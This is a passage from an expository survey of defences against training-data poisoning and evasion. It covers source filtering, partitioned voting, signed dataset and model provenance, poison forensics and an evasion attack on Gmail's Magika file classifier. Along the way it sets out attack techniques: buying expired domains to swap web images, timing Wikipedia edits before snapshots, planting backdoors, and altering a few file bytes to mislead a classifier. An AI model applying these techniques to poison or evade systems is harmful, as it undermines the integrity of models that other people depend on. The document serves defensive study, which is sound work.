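With 1,000 examples from 12 devices, the operator has to train about a dozen models, each leaving out one device's examples, whereas RONI would need at least 1,000 training runs. The method assumes that the attacker controls only some of the sources and that the source records are genuine. An operator without a special record-keeping system can often use the account that submitted an example as its source. For example, a criminal who misreports card payments to mislead a fraud detector cannot easily lie about which card account a payment belongs to.

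### When no examples can be trusted

For operators who don't have the resources to check any of their data, Baracaldo and colleagues suggest splitting each source's examples at random, half for training and half for evaluation. The operator then leaves out one source at a time, as before, but also removes that source's examples from the evaluation set before comparing the two models. Otherwise the attacker's examples would influence the test of whether the attacker's data is harmful.

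In one illustration, a simple classifier learns to tell positive numbers from negative ones using 200 honest examples with slightly noisy labels. A dishonest source adds 10 examples with the value 10 and 20 with the value 1, all labelled as negative. Trained on all the data, the classifier puts the boundary between the two labels at 2.84. Without the dishonest source's examples, it puts the boundary at −0.20, close to the correct value of 0.

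Despite this improvement, measured accuracy falls from 82% to 78% if the dishonest source's examples stay in the evaluation set. The bad classifier agrees with the false labels at 1 because 1 is below its boundary, while the good classifier correctly labels 1 positive and is marked wrong. The operator would therefore keep the dishonest source. If the source's examples are also removed from the evaluation set, accuracy is 93%. The 82% seems to have been measured on the full evaluation set, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. The procedure avoids this problem by testing both models on the reduced set.

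An operator needs source records to do this, because they link each source's training examples to its evaluation examples. But the example has only one dishonest source. If several work together, removing one leaves the others' false labels in the evaluation set, where they can still make a good model look bad. Baracaldo and colleagues leave such collusion to future work, and they tested this version of the filter only on the simple example.

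### How well the source filter worked

Baracaldo and colleagues evaluated the version with trusted examples in a simulation of devices that send data to a central model, a support vector machine. The main experiments used synthetic data with two features and two classes. The attacker took honest examples, switched their labels and moved them towards the other class. Every device was either wholly honest or wholly dishonest.

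The table compares the source filter with an improved version of RONI and with no defence. "Perfect detection" means training only on the honest examples. All accuracies are averages over 20 runs, measured on honest test data.

| Examples per device | Dishonest devices | No defence | Improved RONI | Source filter | Perfect detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 73.5% | 80.2% | 87.3% |
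| 10 | 20% | 50.1% | 50.6% | 75.4% | 90.5% |
| 10 | 30% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 66.5% | 88.8% |
| 10 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 67.0% | 84.6% |
| 10 | 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76.9% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50 | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 50 | 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

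With two classes, guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the attack in the second row made the undefended model useless. The source filter recovered about 25 of the 40 lost percentage points, while RONI recovered almost none.

With 50 examples per device and 10% of devices dishonest, however, the source filter lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%, while RONI raised it to 89.0%. If the filter wrongly removes an honest device, it discards 50 good examples at once. The rule in step 4 makes this more likely because it requires no minimum improvement in accuracy before removing a group. Even when a group has no real effect, the model without it will often do slightly better by chance on a small trusted set. An operator could set a minimum, at the risk of keeping some poisoned groups.

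The averages also look unreliable in places. With 50 examples per device, the source filter's accuracy rose from 73.8% with 40% of devices dishonest to 83.3% with 50%, then fell to 72.8% with 60%. There is no obvious reason for an attack with more devices to do less damage. In a separate experiment with 100 examples per device, the filter gave no improvement once half the devices were dishonest.

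The need for trusted examples is a bigger practical problem. In a test with 1,000 training examples from ten honest and two dishonest devices, the source filter needed at least 120 trusted examples to outperform no defence, and came close to perfect detection with 280. Baracaldo and colleagues also tested the filter against a different poisoning attack on MNIST images of the digits 0 and 4. The filter helped with 90 trusted images and was almost perfect with 150, but the whole training set usually had only 120 images. An operator with 150 verified images could train on those instead. Baracaldo and colleagues did not include a model trained only on the trusted examples, so their results don't show how much the untrusted data left after filtering improved the model.

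Assuming that devices are wholly honest or wholly dishonest also makes filtering easier. Someone trying to poison a mail filter could use one account to label 1,000 messages correctly and 20 falsely. Removing the account might then lower the mail filter's accuracy, because losing the correct labels could do more harm than removing the false ones did good. The operator may also remove honest sources whose data is unusual. If the trusted set contains no messages in Finnish, an account that mostly receives Finnish mail can't improve the measured accuracy, and chance may decide whether the operator keeps it.

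Like RONI, the source filter tests for damage to overall accuracy, which is what the attackers in these experiments aimed to cause. It would probably miss a backdoor that has no effect on ordinary inputs. Retraining a neural network also takes much more computation than retraining a small support vector machine, especially with thousands of sources.

### Limiting the damage with a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, limit what poisoned examples can do without trying to find them. Their method has three steps:

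1. Split the training set into *k* parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the example itself. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by *k* and use the remainder as the number of the part.
2. Train a separate model on each part.
3. Run all *k* models on each new input and return the most common label.

Adding or removing one training example changes one part of the data and so affects only one model. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the result can't change as long as the attacker adds or removes no more than this number of examples:

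*r* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down

Here *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. Suppose 30 of 50 models label a picture "truck" and 11 label it "car". The lead is 19, so *r* is 9 whichever label would win a tie. After nine changes, "truck" still leads 21 to 20 at worst, but a tenth change could reverse the result. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the old version and adds a new one, possibly in a different part. The guarantee also requires that the same data always produce the same model, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random choices made in training.

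The calculation works for any input, including one that contains a backdoor trigger, and the operator doesn't need to know that the trigger exists. If the vote on that input has a large enough margin, a limited number of poisoned examples can't have decided it. The method gives no guarantee against evasion, because an altered input gets a new vote.

### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Because each change can reduce the lead by two, the guarantee can cover at most *k*/2 changes. A larger *k* raises this limit but leaves each model with less data. The table shows results from Levine and Feizi. The last column gives the largest number of changes for which the method correctly labels at least half of the test images and guarantees those labels.

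| Data | Changes covered | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Added or removed images | 1,200 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | Added or removed images | 3,000 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed images | 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed images | 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed images | 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | – |
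| CIFAR-10 | Changed labels only | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | Changed labels only | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |

MNIST is easy enough that a model can learn something useful from 50 images. On CIFAR-10, splitting the data 50 ways leaves 1,000 images per model, and the vote is right only 70% of the time. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10, a much larger network than the ones Levine and Feizi used, is right about 95% of the time. In return for the lower accuracy, the operator gets a guarantee against nine added images in a training set of 50,000. With 250 parts, both the accuracy and the guarantee are worse, because the models disagree so often that the winning class rarely has a large lead.

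The results are much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can then learn general visual features from all the images without their labels. Each model needs its own part of the data only to learn which label goes with which features. This assumption would not hold for the attacks on Gmail, where spammers supplied both the messages and the false reports.

Training needs only modest extra computation, because each example goes into only one model. Training all 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes on one graphics processor, and an operator can train them in parallel. Running them adds more computation, since every input has to go through all 50.

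Later methods use the same idea and are meant to give larger guarantees. They include finite aggregation, the subject of *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), and run-off election, which *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) cites.

### Counting sources instead of examples

A guarantee against nine examples gives little protection if one account can submit thousands. But Levine and Feizi's proof holds for any fixed rule for splitting the data that depends only on the example. If each example includes a record of its source, the rule can assign examples by account or device. All the data from one account then goes into the same part and affects only one vote, no matter how much the account submits.

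With this rule, the 19-vote lead for "truck" protects against nine dishonest accounts. An attacker would need at least ten accounts, in ten different parts, to change the label. An account that alters its old examples still affects only one vote, because the new versions stay in the same part.

The accuracies in the table may not carry over to this arrangement, because Levine and Feizi's rule spread similar images across many parts, whereas examples from one source tend to resemble each other and would stay together. A model trained on data from a few cameras may do badly on pictures from the others, and one very large source could fill most of a part. The operator would have to measure the accuracy and the usual size of the lead on the real data.

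The guarantee is more useful when it is harder for an attacker to control another source. A spammer can easily open ten free email accounts, but gaining control of ten sensors inside a locked factory may be difficult. An operator can make the attack harder by grouping accounts under something less easy to get, such as a payment card or a contract with a supplier.

Public websites are harder to group. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. If the operator treats Wikipedia as one source, those changes affect only one vote, but only one model learns from Wikipedia. If each editor is a source, every model can learn from some of it, but an attacker with many editor accounts can affect many votes. For a large language model, the operator would also have to train dozens of separate models, each on a small share of the text,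 and run them all.

However the data is grouped, the count is only as reliable as the source records, because an attacker who forges those records can make one account look like hundreds.

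## Signed records of data and models, and tracing attacks to their source

An operator who filters or groups training data by source needs records that an attacker can't forge or change undetected. With cryptographic hashes, digital signatures, Merkle trees and append-only logs, the operator can check whether anyone has altered data since its owner signed it. After an attack, these records also help establish who supplied the harmful examples.

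### One changed label among a million files

A hash function turns a file of any size, such as a dataset of a million traffic recordings labelled by vehicle type, into a short number called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one letter in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

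A Merkle tree combines the hashes of all the recordings into one. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, computes the bottom row of the tree, the leaves, like this:

leaf = SHA-256(identifier ‖ label ‖ hash of the recording ‖ hash of its features)

The sign ‖ means that the program joins the items end to end. The features are the numbers that a program calculates from the recording to train the model. The program then hashes the leaves in pairs, which gives 500,000 hashes, and keeps hashing the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. This takes 20 rounds because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

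The dataset's maintainer signs the root with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature belongs to this root, but can't use that key to sign a different root. A single signature therefore covers all the recordings and labels.

Suppose someone breaks into the server after the signing and changes one label from "truck" to "car". That record's leaf changes, and so do the 20 hashes above it, including the root. A training program that recomputes the root detects the mismatch with the signed root and stops. The attacker could replace the stored root too, but would have no valid signature for the new one.

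A user can check one recording without the other 999,999. The maintainer supplies an inclusion proof, the 20 neighbouring hashes on the way from the leaf to the root, which total 640 bytes. The user hashes the recording's entry, combines the result with the first neighbour, hashes again, and continues up the tree. The final hash matches the signed root only if the entry has its original label.

Signatures alone can't stop a dishonest maintainer, or someone who has stolen the key, from signing a second root for an altered dataset and giving it to selected users. A public append-only log makes this easier to discover, because old entries can't be changed and both roots appear in the order they arrived. The log is usually a Merkle tree too, so people who kept one of the log's earlier roots can check that its operator hasn't changed old entries.

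### The same label changed before signing

If an annotator labels the truck "car" before the maintainer builds the tree, the leaf contains the false label from the start. The training program computes the expected root, the signature and the inclusion proof for the mislabelled recording are valid, and the log lists the root under the right date. The checks therefore don't detect the false label, and the model learns from it.

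The checks establish integrity, meaning that the data hasn't changed since the maintainer signed it. Whether the data was trustworthy when signed depends on who recorded and labelled it and how carefully anyone reviewed it. A signature also identifies the person or organisation that vouched for the data, which helps an operator decide what to accept. Earlier signatures are more useful. If every annotator signs each batch on delivery, nobody can alter the labels unnoticed while the maintainer merges the batches, and a false label can be traced to one annotator.

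### Atlas, from measurement to verification

Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, extend these records from a dataset to the whole production of a model. The three Intel researchers have in mind a company that rents its training from an outside provider and exchanges datasets and models through public hubs. The provider, the hub or the company itself may be dishonest, and intruders may have broken into any of them. Atlas deals with this in six steps:

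1. A program on the provider's system hashes every dataset, model and configuration file that goes into or comes out of training. Spoczynski and colleagues call this measurement.
2. The training code runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including its administrator. The hardware also measures the software that starts there.
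3. When training ends, the program lists the inputs, outputs, software and operations, and signs the list with a key generated inside the trusted environment. The result is an attestation of what happened.
4. The attestation includes the hashes of the attestations for its inputs. Someone with the finished model can therefore follow the chain back through fine-tuning and earlier training to the data.
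5. An append-only log stores the attestations, together with the known good hashes of data, models and software, which the researchers call golden values.
6. Before anyone uses a file, a verification service checks the signatures and compares the file's hash with its golden value. It then checks that the environment and operations were the expected ones, and finally follows the chain as far back as the user's policy requires.

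A provider who trains on an altered copy of the data or skips a step would fail these checks, as would a hub that delivers a different model under the same name. But Spoczynski and colleagues assume the golden values are accurate. If someone records the hash of an already poisoned dataset as a known good value, training on it passes every check, as the mislabelled truck did.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested a prototype by fine-tuning the widely used language model BERT and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, mainly because of the time needed to generate the records. At that rate, an operator who retrains every week would add at most the time of about four training runs a year. Verification time grew in proportion to the size of the model, and storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut it by up to half. The researchers describe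 these tests as preliminary and give no absolute times. The prototype also doesn't fully protect models trained on graphics processors, because support for attesting to what those processors do is still limited.

Atlas's threat model excludes evasion and physical attacks on the hardware. Spoczynski and colleagues base their case for Atlas's security on which changes a verifier would notice. Their reasoning is sound for tampering that occurs between signed steps, but they didn't measure attack success rates with or without Atlas, so the paper gives operators no estimate of how many attacks it would prevent.

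### Microsoft's signed manifests

Four years earlier, Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, had adapted a Microsoft system for authenticating news photographs and videos. Their version, VAMP, gives every dataset, program and model a manifest, which is a signed file containing the item's hashes and a description. A model's manifest also links to the manifests of its training data, its software and any earlier model it was built from.

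Stokes and colleagues worked out some practical details that Atlas leaves open. A training program can check a large dataset batch by batch as it loads, but this requires a separate hash for each batch. Developers often settle on a batch size only after trying several, so the manifest needs a set of hashes for every size they might use. VAMP also records manifests in a shared ledger, partly to establish the order in which people published them. A signature alone can't establish this order, because a dishonest signer can set his computer's clock to any date.

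VAMP and Atlas differ mainly in whom the user has to trust. With VAMP, it is the model's creator, who checks the data, trains the model and then writes the manifest. A creator who secretly used other data can sign a false manifest in which all the hashes are correct. In Atlas, the hardware provides evidence of what ran during training. Stokes and colleagues also assume that the computers and software tools in their system are secure, whereas Spoczynski and colleagues treat the training provider as a possible attacker. VAMP's advantage is that the training machine needs no special hardware.

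Stokes and colleagues contrast their method, VAMP, with statistical poison detectors, which produce both false positives and false negatives. A hash comparison is practically never wrong about whether a file has changed, but detectors are used for the harder task of identifying harmful data. They don't report testing VAMP against attacks or measuring its overhead.

### What 48 false labels can do

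Dahme reports attack figures alongside a signed pipeline. He used about 9,600 recordings from road junctions in Melbourne, 84% of cars and only 2.7% of trucks, and trained a small neural network to identify the vehicle. He then relabelled some of the trucks in the training data as cars and retrained the network. The attack success rate is the share of all unaltered truck recordings in the test set that the poisoned model labels "car".

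| False labels | Share of all recordings | Overall accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 2% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

The attack needs few false labels because the training set has only about 182 trucks, so 48 false labels amount to 26% of that class. Dahme also explains why overall accuracy barely changes. If a class makes up a share β of the test data, misclassifying all of it lowers accuracy by at most β, which is about 3 percentage points for trucks. An operator who watches only overall accuracy could easily mistake such a drop for ordinary variation between training runs.

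The experiment is small, however. The percentages fit a test set of 39 trucks and an average over three training runs, so the difference between 94.9% and 95.7% is a single truck in one run. The last row can't be right as described, because it lists 192 relabelled trucks in a training set of 182. The original model was also weak. A program that always answered "car" would be right on 84.4% of the recordings, only 3.2 points less than this model. If the model had recognised every truck before the attack, missing 95.7% of them afterwards would have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy didn't fall at all with 48 false labels. The model was probably already missing many trucks, though Dahme doesn't report how many it recognised.

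Dahme also tried to plant a backdoor by adding a small white square, as a trigger, to the picture of the sound that the network receives. The poisoned model labelled 94.87% of trucks "car" both with and without the square, because the false labels had already caused the model to misclassify them.

In Dahme's proposed defence, every stage from annotation to training signs its output, and the training program stops if the Merkle root doesn't match. He uses signatures designed to withstand quantum computers, since people may rely on training records for a decade or more. When he gave the program a poisoned list of labels, it stopped as intended. He didn't measure the attack success rate with the defence in place, and that rate would depend entirely on whether the attacker falsifies the labels before or after they are signed. An intruder who edits them after signing would fail, but a dishonest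 annotation company, which Dahme includes among the possible attackers, would succeed because it would sign its own false labels.

Measuring accuracy separately for each class is a much simpler check, and it would have exposed this attack if the original model could recognise trucks. Dahme lists it as effective against false labels but not against backdoors. In his experiment it would have worked equally well against both, because unmarked trucks were misclassified just as often.

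### When web data changes for innocent reasons

Hash checks have little downside when nobody has a good reason to change the files, but web data changes all the time. Large image datasets such as LAION-400M contain captions and links but no images, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Each user downloads the images separately, possibly years after the maintainer collected the links.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) describe split-view poisoning, in which an attacker exploits the delay between when a dataset's links are collected and when someone downloads the images. Some of the domain names in the links expire, and anyone can buy them and put different images at the old addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Carlini and colleagues bought a few domains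 from each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any images. In six months, they counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They also tested the effect on a model trained in their laboratory, replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, without changing any captions. The model then gave a chosen picture the label they wanted in 60% of cases. They searched two datasets for signs of such an attack and found none.

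The obvious defence is for the maintainer to publish a hash of every image at the time of collection, so that the download program can discard any image that no longer matches. At Carlini and colleagues' suggestion, six datasets now publish such hashes. But a website may also resize an image, compress it again or replace it with a sharper version, and each of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images, with what the same links returned in 2023:

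| | Images |
|---|---|
| In the 2018 download | 3.3 million |
| Still online in 2023 | 2.9 million |
| Still online with the same hash | 1.1 million |
| Rejected by a hash check | 1.8 million |

The check would discard 62% of the images that are still available. About 1% of the dataset, or 34,000 images, was on expired domains when Carlini and colleagues looked in 2022. An operator would therefore lose more than 50 images for every one that an attacker could have taken over through an expired domain. A perceptual hash, which stays nearly the same when an image changes slightly, would keep more of the harmless images, but Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on it because an attacker can design a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original.

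Hashes don't help if the content is already malicious when the maintainer collects it. Wikipedia publishes copies of all its articles on a fixed schedule and copies them in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. Moderators may reverse the edit within minutes, but it stays in the published copy, and a signature on that copy would cover the vandalism too. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles this way, leaving aside bans and limits on editing. This is the estimate that Souly and colleagues cite.

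The remedy is to give moderators time to correct malicious edits before the copy is final. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an edit that survived for 2.5 hours, the average, would have about a one in ten chance of being copied. Wikipedia could also hold the copy back for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. Both measures would work less well for rarely visited articles and for languages with few moderators.

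### Signing finished models

A finished model is easier to protect than web data because nobody should change it after release. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a tool for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any format and size. According to Google (2025), the tool is meant to let users verify that an application is running exactly the model its developers created. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents the common format for signing models that OpenSSF released that June.

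Developers can sign models with their own keys or through Sigstore, a service that links a signature to an online identity. The examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking a model to specify whose signature they expect. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the model and sign the replacement under another name, and the signature would still be valid.

The companies behind the format were also early users. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that the format is also part of Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. These accounts cover signing and don't establish how many users check the signatures. Support for checking was poor for two older datasets of face images. Both came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues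 examined the six most popular download programs for each, only one per dataset could check them.

A signature on a model's parameters also doesn't cover the model's other files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) points out that templates and configuration files help determine what users see, yet are often poorly protected. An attacker who changes them can alter the system's output without changing the signed parameters, so developers should sign the whole package.

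In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance on securing data used in AI systems. It recommends tracking where data comes from, checking its integrity with hashes, and signing changes with quantum-resistant signatures. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, sets out maturity levels for adopting signatures.

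Evidence from daily use is still scarce. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and provenance for machine-learning systems. Many proposed a design or prototype, but fewer tested one under realistic production conditions.

### From one error to the examples behind it

Signed records can't identify the harmful examples in a dataset that was poisoned before signing. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, look for them after an attack has succeeded. Their method starts with one input that the model got wrong, such as a photograph with a backdoor trigger, and the wrong label it received. The operator also needs the model and all its training data. The search has five steps:

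1. For each training example, calculate how the model's last layer would have to change for the model to "know nothing" about that example, meaning that it gives every label the same probability.
2. Divide the examples into two clusters according to these changes. Poisoned examples serve the same purpose, so they tend to end up together.
3. Make the model unlearn one cluster. This is a short round of extra training in which the model learns to give equal probabilities on that cluster and the usual answers on everything else.
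4. Run the misclassified input again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong label as before, the attack didn't depend on this cluster, and the search can drop it.
5. Divide the remaining examples again, and continue until there is no further cluster to drop. The examples that are left are the ones responsible.

In one attack on a CIFAR-10 model, the average loss for the attacker's label was 0.09, which corresponds to a probability of about 91%. After the model unlearned a cluster of clean training images, the loss fell to 0.02, or 98%, because poisoned images made up a larger share of the remaining training data. After it unlearned a poisoned cluster, the loss was 6.91, or 0.1%.

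Shan and colleagues found that an existing method, which estimates the influence of each example separately, worked much worse. Its precision and recall were below 69% on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it hadn't finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

### Precision, recall and running time

Precision is the share of examples flagged by the search that are poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned examples that the search flags. Shan and colleagues averaged both over 1,000 misclassified inputs for each attack. The times are for a computer with one graphics processor.

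| Attack | Training data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNet | ImageNet | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan | 2.6 million faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Physical backdoor | 762 faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Witches' Brew | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
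| Witches' Brew | ImageNet | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | 600,000 programs | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

In the first four rows, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them false labels. The physical backdoor's trigger is a pair of glasses. The other attacks leave the labels correct and subtly alter the examples, which makes these attacks harder to trace. On CIFAR-10, the search took an average of 10.7 rounds for Bullseye Polytope and 3.2 for BadNet. Using five computers instead of one cut the longest search from 209 minutes to about 50.

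The poisoned examples that the search misses seem to contribute less to the attack than the ones it finds. When Shan and colleagues removed only the missed images from the physical backdoor's training data, the attack success rate fell by 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when they removed the same number of poisoned images at random.

An operator may not know whether poisoning caused an error. If unlearning each of the first two clusters on its own removes the wrong label, Shan and colleagues conclude that the cause was something else, such as an evasion attack. They tested this on 2,000 evasion attacks and 500 ordinary mistakes, and the method classified none of them as poisoning.

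### Attackers who try to mislead the search

Shan and colleagues then let the attacker know how the search works, and tried several ways to defeat it:

- Making poisoned examples resemble clean ones in their effect on the model.
- Using a trigger that works only on certain kinds of image.
- Adding harmless "helper" examples that fill the gap between the clean and poisoned clusters.
- Splitting the poisoned examples into two groups that are as different as possible.
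- Planting two triggers and using both in the same input.

They also raised the poisoned share of the training data to as much as 50%. None of this hid the poisoned examples, and several of the tricks mostly harmed the attack. For the Trojan backdoor, making the poisoned faces resemble clean ones cut the attack's success rate on inputs with the trigger to 28.3%, while precision was still 95.9% and recall 96.7%. With 10,000 helper examples, the attack worked on 21.0% of such inputs, and precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%. That drop is larger than the worst case of "less than 4%" given in Shan and colleagues' summary.

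These results are encouraging, but the people who designed the search also designed the attacks used to test it. Independent testers of evasion defences often found stronger attacks than the designers had. The experiments also covered only image and malware classifiers, so they don't establish that the search would find 250 poisoned documents in a large language model's training text.

Shan and colleagues warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone crafts an input that makes the search point to an innocent supplier's data. They didn't test how hard this would be, and they recommend that a person confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

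### From examples to a supplier

The search produces a list of training examples, and source records show who supplied each one. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, and all of them came from one supplier, who delivered 6,000 images in total. At the precision and recall in the table's first row, the search flags 4,945 poisoned images and about 25 clean ones. If the 25 came from other suppliers, the list contains 82% of the dishonest supplier's images and fewer than 0.1% of everyone else's. The operator should compare these shares instead of the raw counts, because a very large honest supplier could have more images on the list than a small dishonest one.

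Tracing the attack is harder if 5,000 different accounts each supplied one poisoned image, because the 25 owners of the wrongly named images would look just like the attackers. An error rate of one in 200 is acceptable for deleting images but too high for accusing people.

The records also have to be reliable, which Shan and colleagues treat as an open problem. Signatures partly solve it. If each supplier signs a hash of every image on delivery, the operator can compare it with a hash of the image used in training. If the two match, the supplier can't plausibly deny having delivered the image in that form, unless someone stole the signing key. This doesn't prove bad intent, since the supplier may have bought the image from someone else or downloaded it from an expired domain. If the hashes differ, someone changed the image after delivery, and the operator should look for a breach in its own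 systems.

### What retraining costs

Once an operator has found the poisoned examples, the most dependable way to repair the model is to remove them and retrain it from the beginning, which takes as much computing as the original training. Shan and colleagues didn't measure how much computing this requires. For a mail filter that is retrained every week, the repair adds little computing, because the operator can leave the bad examples out of the next run. Until then, the operator can use the model records to find and restore the last version trained before the supplier's first delivery. For a large language model, a new training run may be too expensive.

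Splitting the data in advance makes the repair much faster. With Levine and Feizi's voting method, an operator who keeps all of a supplier's examples in the same part has to retrain only one model. With 50 parts on CIFAR-10, retraining it would take about a minute and a half, though the vote is less accurate than an ordinary model.

The operator can also train the model further on clean data or apply the kind of unlearning that the search uses, both of which take little compute. Neither guarantees that the backdoor is gone, so the operator should test the repaired model on the input that started the investigation and on other inputs with the same trigger.

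The operator may also have to retrain other models, because developers often build new models on top of old ones and a backdoor can survive in the new ones. With VAMP's pointers or the chain of attestations in Atlas, an operator can look up which models depend on a poisoned dataset. Maruseac (2025) proposes doing this across organisations by combining signatures with published lists of each model's components, though this was still a plan. Retraining each affected model adds to the cost, and its owner has to find out about the problem first.

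## A deployed case: the file-type classifier in Gmail

Signed records don't protect a genuine model from evasion. Google faced this problem with Magika, a small neural network that identifies file types. Gmail uses it to help choose which malware scanner should examine an attachment. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled Magika by changing a few bytes in each file. They then compared six defences and worked with Google engineers to put one into production.

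All ten researchers worked at Google or Google DeepMind, and some of them had developed Magika. They could therefore test a real security system with its operator's permission, which outsiders rarely get. The drawback is that the people who designed the defence also evaluated it. One of the ten, Nicholas Carlini, had broken many other researchers' defences, so the attacks were probably stronger than in most such evaluations.

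### How Magika routes attachments

Running every malware scanner on every attachment would be too slow and expensive. Nasr and colleagues describe a three-stage process. A fast check looks for signatures, which are byte patterns typical of malware. If it finds none, one or more classifiers identify the file's type. The system then sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs.

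A file's name is a poor guide to its type because the sender can change it. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network trained to recognise 113 file types from content alone. The network reads only 1,536 bytes, 512 each from the beginning, middle and end of the file, so a huge file takes about as long as a small one. On 1.2 million test files, its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99%. The best older tool scored 88%, even counting only the types it supported.

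A wrong label weakens detection because each specialised scanner looks for malware in one type of file. If Magika labels a malicious PDF as a Windows program, the file may go to the scanner for Windows programs and never reach the PDF scanner. The attacker then doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner, which would be much harder.

In ordinary use, Magika improves detection. Fratantonio and colleagues estimate that every day it sends Microsoft Office malware scanners several million files they would have missed if Gmail had relied on older tools or file extensions. The older tools are also easy to fool. The widely used `file` tool labels some short pieces of JavaScript as plain text unless someone removes the spaces around an equals sign. Going back to such tools would therefore mean detecting much less malware without making the routing much harder to attack.

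### How few bytes the attack needed

Google had published Magika's parameters, and Gmail was using the same ones, so anyone could prepare a white-box attack on part of Gmail's security without breaking into Google. Fratantonio and colleagues had warned that publishing the parameters might leave Magika open to evasion, and had never claimed that it was robust.

Nasr and colleagues adapted GCG, an attack on language models, to work on the bytes of a file. The adapted attack uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect Magika's output, then searches for replacement values. They tested it on 1,130 files, ten of each type. The attack success rate is the share of files that Magika mislabels after the change, and the perturbation budget is the number of bytes changed.

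The researchers first ignored whether a changed file would still open. Changing fewer than three bytes was enough to make the classifier misclassify over half the files, and changing five was enough for 90%. They then changed only bytes that don't affect what a file does, such as those in comments, and tested seven formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG, JavaScript and ELF, the format of Linux programs. With 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded at least 90% of the time for every format, and with more it always succeeded. Word and Excel files needed the most changes.

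Magika reads only a small part of a large file, so thirteen bytes make up 0.85% of its input even when the file is several megabytes long. Attacks on other kinds of classifier change a similar proportion of the input.

The 90% figure measures errors by Magika, not malware delivered by Gmail. Some wrong labels may do no harm, since a Word file labelled as an Excel file could still go to a scanner for Office malware. Nasr and colleagues don't report how many of the wrong labels would have led to the wrong scanner. They also used the same 1,130 files in all their experiments, which would mean only ten files for each of the seven formats, or 70 across all seven.

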